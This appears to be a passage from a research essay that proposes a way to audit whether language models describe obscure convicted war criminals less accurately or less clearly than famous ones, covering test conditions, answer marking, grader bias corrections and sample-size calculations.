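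Disagreement between graders also limits what small score differences can show. On a sample of answers, GPT-5 graded 0.6 points higher than Gemini on average, and a Qwen model graded 0.5 points lower than Gemini. GPT-5 and the Qwen model therefore differed by about 1.1 points on a five-point scale, more than twice the gap between the best and worst models on the moral questions.

### Villains in fiction

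If safety training taught models to react only to a few notorious names, it should have little effect on the villains of novels, most of whom no safety trainer ever considered. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, asked models to play 800 fictional characters, 200 from each of four moral levels. Each prompt told the model that it was an expert actor and supplied the character's profile and a scene. Another model then looked for inconsistencies between the performance and the character, and gave each a severity from 1 to 5. The score was

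$$S = 5 - 0.5D - 0.1D_m + 0.15T$$

where $D$ is the sum of the severities, $D_m$ is the worst single one, and $T$ is the number of turns the character speaks. For instance, a performance with four turns and two inconsistencies, of severity 1 and 2, scores 5 − 1.5 − 0.2 + 0.6, or 3.9.

| Moral level | Average score |
|---|---|
| Moral paragons | 3.21 |
| Flawed but good | 3.13 |
| Egoists | 2.71 |
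| Villains | 2.61 |

Scores fell as characters became less moral, whether the prompt put the role in the first or third person. Models were worst at portraying traits such as deceitfulness and manipulativeness, and often replaced subtle malice with crude aggression. Yi and colleagues blame safety training, and report that models with more of it did particularly badly.

Most of the decline, 0.42 of the 0.60 points, came between flawed-but-good characters and egoists. An aversion to atrocity cannot explain that drop, because egoists are selfish but not necessarily malicious. Manipulative characters may simply be harder to write, since they say one thing and intend another. Differences between models are also poor evidence about safety training, because models differ in many other ways.

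The benchmark does not show whether fame matters. Yi and colleagues balanced the test set by moral level, not by fame, and the profiles let a model play someone it had never encountered. Their two printed examples, Jean Valjean from *Les Misérables* and Joffrey Baratheon from the *Game of Thrones* novels, are both famous. If safety training did cause the decline, its effects reach well beyond notorious historical names, which counts against the narrowest version of the cue account. But the effect on the benchmark's characters would be a general awkwardness about bad people rather than sound judgement.

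The awkwardness could also make models less useful for teaching history. A teacher might ask a chatbot to write a scene in which Gacumbitsi addresses a meeting in April 1994. A model with the habits that Yi and colleagues describe might portray him as a ranting brute, and the class would learn little about how a respected mayor persuaded people to kill their neighbours.

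## How to test for a difference by fame

A direct test would keep the crime the same and vary only the perpetrator's fame. Nobody has run the following design, and every result given for it is invented.

An auditor would identify several hundred people convicted of mass atrocities, match well-known ones with little-known ones who did similar things, and ask models about each person with and without supplying the facts. The hardest parts are finding enough people and grading the answers fairly.

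### Choosing the people

Court convictions are the safest starting point, because a judgment sets out in detail what a person did. The International Criminal Tribunal for Rwanda (ICTR) indicted 93 people, acquitted 14 and convicted about 60, according to the ICTR's *Key Figures of Cases*. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) indicted 161 people, and Northeastern University counts 89 convictions, 18 acquittals and 13 cases that went to national courts. The university's *case summaries* cover every ICTY case that ended in a conviction or an acquittal and link to the court's own pages, so an auditor could use them to write short factual records.

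The two tribunals supply about 150 convicted people, but the test needs about 400. The rest would have to come from other courts, such as the Polish and German courts that tried Nazi crimes or the Argentine courts that tried officers of the 1976–83 dictatorship. Wikidata can help the auditor find them because its entries have a field for the crime a person was convicted of. But volunteers fill in that field, and they are least likely to have done so for obscure people. The auditor would also need to check each conviction against the judgment.

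Obscure perpetrators are easy to find in such lists, but courts have not convicted 200 world-famous people of atrocities. Hitler, Stalin and Pol Pot, for example, never stood before an international tribunal. "Famous" would therefore have to mean the better-known part of the sample. Instead of comparing two groups, the auditor could also test whether sound answers become rarer as fame falls. This would use everyone in the sample, including moderately known people like Bagosora. Either test needs a measure of fame, ideally the number of passages in the training text that name a person together with his crimes. If the training text is private, the auditor could use page views instead.

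Matching the famous people with similar obscure ones matters more than the exact measure of fame. If most of the famous people were German and most of the obscure ones Rwandan, the test would compare countries. Even a single court's list can be lopsided. Of the 161 names in *List of people indicted in the ICTY*, 94 are Serbs and 29 are Croats. The auditor should therefore compare people from the same conflict and match them as closely as possible on crime, rank and number of victims.

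Zdravko Tolimir would be a good counterpart to Ratko Mladić. Like Mladić, he was a Bosnian Serb general whom the ICTY convicted of genocide at Srebrenica and sentenced to life in prison, but few people outside the region have heard of him. The match is imperfect because Mladić was Tolimir's commander and was also convicted over the siege of Sarajevo, so the factual records for the two men should cover only Srebrenica.

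### Four ways of asking

Every model would get the same request, "Tell me about" followed by a name, in four conditions.

| Condition | Name | Facts supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Name only | Real perpetrator | None |
| Name and record | Real perpetrator | Neutral record of the deeds |
| Invented name and record | Invented | The same record |
| Innocent name | Real or invented person who committed no such crime | None |

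Web search should be off, because otherwise the first condition would test the search engine as well as the model's recall. A separate run with search on would show what users of a particular chatbot get.

Comparing the first two conditions measures how much failing to recall the facts affects a model's answers. If the model gives a poor account of Tolimir from his name alone but a sound one once it has the record, the problem was missing facts rather than poor judgement. If it still describes him more mildly than Mladić when given equivalent records for both, missing facts cannot be the reason.

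Comparing the second and third conditions measures the pull of the name, much as the audit of politicians' names did. The third condition also checks the matching. Suppose a model clearly condemns the person in the following shares of answers:

| | Famous person's record | Obscure person's record | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real name | 96% | 88% | 8 points |
| Invented name | 93% | 91% | 2 points |

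Fame can't explain the 2-point difference found with invented names, so the famous people's deeds were probably slightly worse or their records more explicit. The other 6 points come from the names.

This comparison fails if the model recognises the real person behind the invented name. A record of a mayor who gave the signal for a massacre at a church in Nyarubuye fits only Gacumbitsi, and models would recognise famous cases more often than obscure ones. The auditor could change the places and dates, then ask the model in a new conversation who the record describes and analyse the recognised cases separately. The auditor would also need to search for each invented name to make sure it doesn't belong to a real person.

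The fourth condition tests whether a model tends to condemn people by default. A model that accuses any unfamiliar Rwandan man of taking part in the genocide would do well in the other three conditions and be dangerous to use. The innocent names should come from the same countries and generations as the perpetrators', and some should belong to real local officials whom nobody has accused of anything. The auditor should not publish what models wrote about these officials. If a model accuses none of 400 innocent people, its true rate of false accusation is probably below about 0.75%.

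Acquitted defendants are a harder test of the same habit. The two tribunals acquitted 32 people in total, and the records of those cases contain the words "genocide" and "massacre" as often as the records of convictions do. A model that has learned to respond to those words rather than to the findings will condemn an acquitted defendant when it should report the charge and the acquittal. Thirty-two people are too few to measure a small difference, but a model that condemned ten of them would clearly have a problem.

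### What goes into the record

The records should all be about the same length and use plain verbs such as "killed" and "ordered", without adjectives. They should not cite a United Nations court for one man's deeds and a newspaper for another's. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) cites earlier work in which naming a source biased what models wrote.

If a record ends with "the court convicted him of genocide," a model can reach the right judgement by copying that sentence. Half of the records should therefore describe only the deeds. Every version of an acquittal record should include the outcome, because the acquittal changes the correct answer.

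Even when a test gives the model only a record of bare deeds, much of the work of finding the morally relevant facts has already been done. In *Beyond Verdicts*, a 2026 survey of 69 papers that evaluate models' moral competence, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar found that almost all the papers used short cases in which those facts already stood out. They compare this to doing 99% of the work for the model and testing it on the last 1%. By their count, only one paper required models to pick out the relevant facts from a raw stream of information.

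When a user asks about an obscure perpetrator, the model may be drawing on a long biography, from training or from a web page, in which two sentences about a massacre sit between a list of promotions and an account of road building. The auditor could imitate this with a second, longer version of each record that places the same deeds among a page of ordinary career details. If models judged everyone soundly from the short record but overlooked obscure people's crimes in the long one, their weakness would be in noticing the relevant facts. A famous name could hide that weakness by prompting the model to look for the crimes.

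### Wording and language

Small changes in wording can change a model's moral verdict. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, repeated an earlier study in which models chose whom a self-driving car should spare when its brakes failed. They found that the option that spared more people was "Case 1" about three quarters of the time, so a model that always answered "Case 1" would appear to favor saving more lives. They then balanced the options and gave four models 16 versions of each dilemma, with changes as minor as replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)". The best of the four, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, gave the same answer in all 16 versions for only 12.6% of the dilemmas.

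Oh and Demberg also tested clear-cut cases, in which one option killed people and the other spared them. These are a better comparison for genocide than dilemmas are, because the right judgement isn't in doubt. The same Llama model chose correctly 99% of the time with "Case" labels and 94% with letters. But only 64.5% of its answers stayed the same across all 16 versions, partly because one version listed option B before option A. These models are old, but an auditor who uses a single wording can still find a difference that has nothing to do with the people in the question.

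An auditor can and should avoid multiple choice here. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) gave four models 2,939 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they behaved badly. Small edits to the text changed 7.5% of verdicts, about as many as changed when a model answered again. When the researchers removed the list of possible verdicts and let models reply freely, 55% of verdicts changed. About a fifth of the free replies contained no verdict, and the share that blamed the person asking fell from 38% to 9%.

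Some of that drop may reflect politeness to the user, which wouldn't affect a verdict on a dead war criminal. Verdicts that blamed the other person in the conflict were also by far the most stable when the text changed. Still, the gap between famous and obscure perpetrators could be quite different for "Was Tolimir a criminal? Yes or no" than for "Tell me about Tolimir", and people mostly ask the second kind of question. Testing four open wordings, such as "Who was Zdravko Tolimir?" and "Write a short biography of Zdravko Tolimir", should be enough to reveal a result that depends on one of them. If the auditor also asks a model to compare two perpetrators, each pair has to appear in both orders. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) describes this as standard practice, because models tend to favour an option based on its position.

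Researchers should ask the model each question both in English and in the language of most writing about the person concerned. Suppose that in English a model gives sound answers about 90% of the famous people and 60% of the obscure ones. If the figures in the local languages are 88% and 85%, the weak answers come from asking in English. If they are 88% and 58%, language is not the problem and fame probably is. Native speakers should translate the records, since a neutral English word may have only a loaded equivalent. This could easily happen with "Vietnamese" in Khmer, which has a derogatory word for the Vietnamese.

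### Marking the answers

Each answer gets four separate marks, for facts, judgement, caveat and abstention. The fact mark could count four items: who the person was, when and where the crimes happened, what he did, and what the court decided. The three invented answers from an earlier section about Gacumbitsi, and a fourth that declines, would score as follows.

| Answer | Facts | Judgement | Caveat | Abstention |
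|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consists entirely of facts | 4 of 4 | Clear | No | No |
| "Unrest" and a good reputation | 2 of 4 | Softened | No | No |
| Ends with a lesson about hatred | 2 of 4 | Missing | Yes | No |
| "I have no reliable information about him" | 0 of 4 | None | No | Yes |

The second and third answers get the same mark for facts but fail in different ways, and a single score out of ten would hide that difference. The judgement mark also needs a category for answers that are too harsh, such as one that calls Bagosora guilty of conspiracy. Abstention counts as sound only when the model has no record in front of it, so a model that has the court's findings and still declines to describe the man fails.

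The grader should mark a judgement as sound only if it rests on something the person did. A model that confused Tolimir with someone else might condemn him for the siege of Sarajevo, and its verdict would be right only by luck. Snoswell and colleagues found that 68 of the 69 papers scored models' verdicts, while 27 assessed the quality of the reasoning and only three tested whether models could identify when they needed more information.

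Snoswell and colleagues also object to scoring moral answers against a single correct answer, because reasonable people disagree about most hard moral questions. They make an exception for extreme cases, and organising a massacre is surely one. But their objection is a good reason to leave out people like Bandera, whose responsibility historians still dispute.

### Graders who don't know the person either

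A test of this size produces far too many answers for people to mark. With 400 perpetrators, three conditions, four wordings, two languages and five repetitions, the test would produce 48,000 answers per model, and 400 innocent names would add 16,000. Most auditors would use another language model to grade the answers, and that model may contain no more information about Gacumbitsi than the one it is grading.

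The grader therefore needs to see the record. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) had six models rate answers known to be right. The models gave them a high rating 73.3% of the time when they relied on their own knowledge and 97.5% of the time when they could see the correct answer. In *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024), models that had answered a question wrongly still graded other answers to it accurately when given the correct answer.

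Some graders ignore the reference answer they are given, though. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) gave thirteen models a false reference answer and told them to mark by it alone. On a set of science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8% because it kept marking by what it had learned in training. The graders ignored the false answer more when it named a famous person than when it named an obscure one. GPT-5's accuracy never fell by more than 2.8 percentage points.

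In an audit of perpetrators the record would be true, so it would conflict with what the grader had learned only where that was false or outdated. A grader that had learned Gacumbitsi's original sentence might mark "life imprisonment" as an error. Replacing his name with a placeholder in both the record and the answer would make this less likely, and would also hide his fame from the grader. Guerra and colleagues point to clinical trials, where the doctors who assess patients often don't know who received which treatment. For the same reason, the grader's input should not reveal which condition an answer came from.

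A grader that is wrong equally often about everyone does little harm to a comparison. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) warns that results become biased or unstable when a grader's accuracy is uneven across the test, and fame could easily make it uneven. If $s$ is the true share of sound answers, $t$ the share of sound answers that the grader passes, and $f$ the share of unsound answers that it passes by mistake, the measured share is

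$$m = s t + (1-s) f$$

Suppose 80% of answers are sound in both groups, and the grader passes 95% of the sound answers. It passes 30% of the unsound answers about obscure people but 5% of the unsound answers about famous people, because it spots the errors in those. The measured share of sound answers is then 77% for the famous and 82% for the obscure. A model that is equally reliable on both groups would appear to do better on the obscure one.

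The auditor can correct for this by having people mark a random sample from each group, estimating $t$ and $f$ for that group, and solving for $s$:

$$s = \frac{m - f}{t - f}$$

For the obscure group this gives (0.82 − 0.30) / (0.95 − 0.30), which is the true 80%. Using a single estimate of the grader's accuracy for both groups would leave the bias in place.

Hand-marked samples also show which kinds of answers a grader marks reliably. Abstentions are easy to recognise. In *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), a grader that marked answers as correct, wrong or declined agreed with a person in at least 98% of cases. Long-tail questions are harder to grade, but *Blind Men and the Elephant* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with human markers on 90% to 93% of four leading models' answers to such questions. Its marks were slightly too high for all four models.

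Exaggeration is much harder to catch. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) marked 30 parts of answers by hand and agreed with the grading model on 28 of them. After it added a category for answers that add a claim to a correct one, agreement fell to 20 of 30 with one grader and 22 of 30 with a stronger one. Some of the mistakes were in the hand marking. Graders have to make the same kind of distinction between "convicted of genocide" and "convicted of planning the genocide", so people should check every answer marked as too harsh and a sample of those marked as clear.

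Graders also agree more often when there are fewer categories. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva had two people sort free replies into five kinds of verdict, the two agreed on 66%. They agreed on 89% when the only question was whether the reply blamed the person asking. An auditor might therefore base the main result on whether the answer makes the perpetrator's guilt clear, and treat the finer grades as extra detail. Ortu and colleagues used a majority vote of three grading models, which protects against errors specific to one model but not against gaps in knowledge that all three share.

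### Separating recall from judgement

Once the answers have their marks, the auditor can fill in the formula from the start of the discussion, written here with probabilities:

$$P(\text{sound}) = P(\text{recall})\,P(\text{sound} \mid \text{recall}) + P(\text{no recall})\,P(\text{sound} \mid \text{no recall})$$

The vertical bar means "given that", so the second factor is the share of answers that are sound among those in which the model recalled the deeds. The last factor is mostly the share of abstentions.

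| | Recalls the deeds | Sound if it recalls them | Sound if it doesn't | Sound overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.91 |
| Obscure, equal judgement | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.44 |
| Obscure, weaker judgement | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.34 |

In the second row, the model judges obscure people exactly as well as famous ones when it has the facts, so the whole gap of 0.47 comes from recall. In the third row, its judgement of obscure people is also weaker, which lowers the result by another 0.10. The overall figures of 0.91 and 0.34 alone don't show how much of the difference comes from each cause.

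The auditor should publish all the factors, not just each one's share of the gap, because the shares depend on the order in which the factors are changed. Starting from the famous row and weakening judgement first lowers the result from 0.91 to 0.67, so judgement accounts for a loss of 0.24 instead of 0.10. Poor judgement lowers the result more when the model recalls more, because the model then has more opportunities to judge.

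The name-only answers also give a biased estimate of the middle factor. The 40% of obscure people whose deeds a model recalls are probably the better documented ones, and may also be the ones writers have condemned most plainly. Supplying the record solves this, because the model then has the facts about everyone. The name-only condition is best for measuring recall and abstention, and the condition with the record is best for measuring judgement.

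### How many people the test needs

A difference between two groups can arise by chance, particularly when the groups are small. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for how many questions a test needs to detect a difference of a given size. For two separate groups of people, with true shares of sound answers $p_1$ and $p_2$, the number needed in each is

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

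The two $z$ values depend on how sure the auditor wants to be. The usual standards are at most a 5% chance of reporting a difference when none exists and an 80% chance of detecting a real one. These give values of 1.96 and 0.84, and the square of their sum is about 7.85. To tell 90% from 80%, the auditor needs 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.16) / 0.01, or about 196 people in each group.

| Famous | Obscure | People needed in each group |
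|---|---|---|
| 91% | 44% | about 12 |
| 95% | 70% | about 33 |
| 90% | 80% | about 196 |
| 90% | 85% | about 680 |

A dozen people in each group would be enough to detect a large gap in recall, although the formula is only approximate for groups that small. The second row shows the weaker judgement from the previous example. Since the model in that example recalls the deeds of only 40% of the obscure people, an auditor who relied on name-only answers would need about 80 obscure people to find 33 usable ones. An auditor who supplied the record would need only 33. A pilot study could therefore use little more than the ICTY's list to test the bolder claim about safety training, that models judge obscure perpetrators too mildly even when they have the facts. The pilot would miss a difference of five points, which no realistic sample could reliably detect between two separate groups.

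Asking about each person several times helps, up to a point. In one of Miller's examples, which compares two models on 198 questions, asking each question ten times instead of once reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Repetition reduces the randomness from the model's answers but not from the auditor's choice of people, so asking once about each of 200 people is better than asking ten times about each of 20. Miller also advises against making a model's output less random to get steadier scores, because this changes the behaviour being tested.

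Answers to the same question in different languages also don't count as independent results, because a model that knows nothing about Tolimir in English probably knows little about him in Serbian. On a mathematics test that contains the same questions in ten languages, Miller found that the true margin of error was 1.9 times as wide as one calculated as if the answers were independent. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, it was three times as wide. The comparison between real and invented names benefits from this kind of dependence because it uses each record twice, so differences between the records largely cancel out and a smaller sample is enough.

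Ranking several models by their difference by fame will probably produce many statistical ties. *evalci* (2026), which presents free software for these calculations, reanalyses a public comparison of models and finds that chance could explain a third of the gaps between adjacent models.

### Problems that a larger sample would not solve

Perpetrators with long court judgments are not the most obscure ones. Most people who killed in Rwanda or Bosnia left no detailed public record, so an auditor could neither write a fair account of their deeds nor check a model's answer against one. Models presumably recall less about these people, so the test would understate how much recall declines with obscurity. Extending the trend to people outside the sample would be guesswork.

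Convictions also reflect whom somebody chose to prosecute. According to *History of the ex-Yugoslav war crimes court*, the ICTY existed to try those "most responsible", and it charged heads of state, army chiefs and other high- and mid-level leaders. Most ordinary soldiers and guards who were tried faced national courts. A government that won a war may have tried its enemies and spared its own officers. The results would therefore apply to convicted perpetrators. Models might treat others differently, such as a militia leader who was never caught, because there is no verdict to repeat. The auditor could add a smaller group of people whose guilt historians have established without a trial, and report its results separately. This group could include Hitler and a few others too famous to leave out.

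The third problem is that publishing the test cases could make the test less accurate for later models. Snoswell and colleagues found that 66 of the 69 papers in their survey used fixed sets of cases, which newer models may have been trained on. The effect could be severe for obscure people. If only a few dozen passages mention a man, a public file with his name, a record of his crimes and a reference answer would add noticeably to what is written about him. The next generation of models could then recall him better than others who are just as obscure, and the test would underestimate the difference by fame.

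The courts have already published the names, so keeping them secret is pointless. The auditor could publish the method, the marking rules and a few examples, but not reveal the other records or which people it chose. It could also invent new names for every run with little effort. Other researchers could not fully check the results without the withheld material, so an independent group should hold a copy of it and rerun the test on request.
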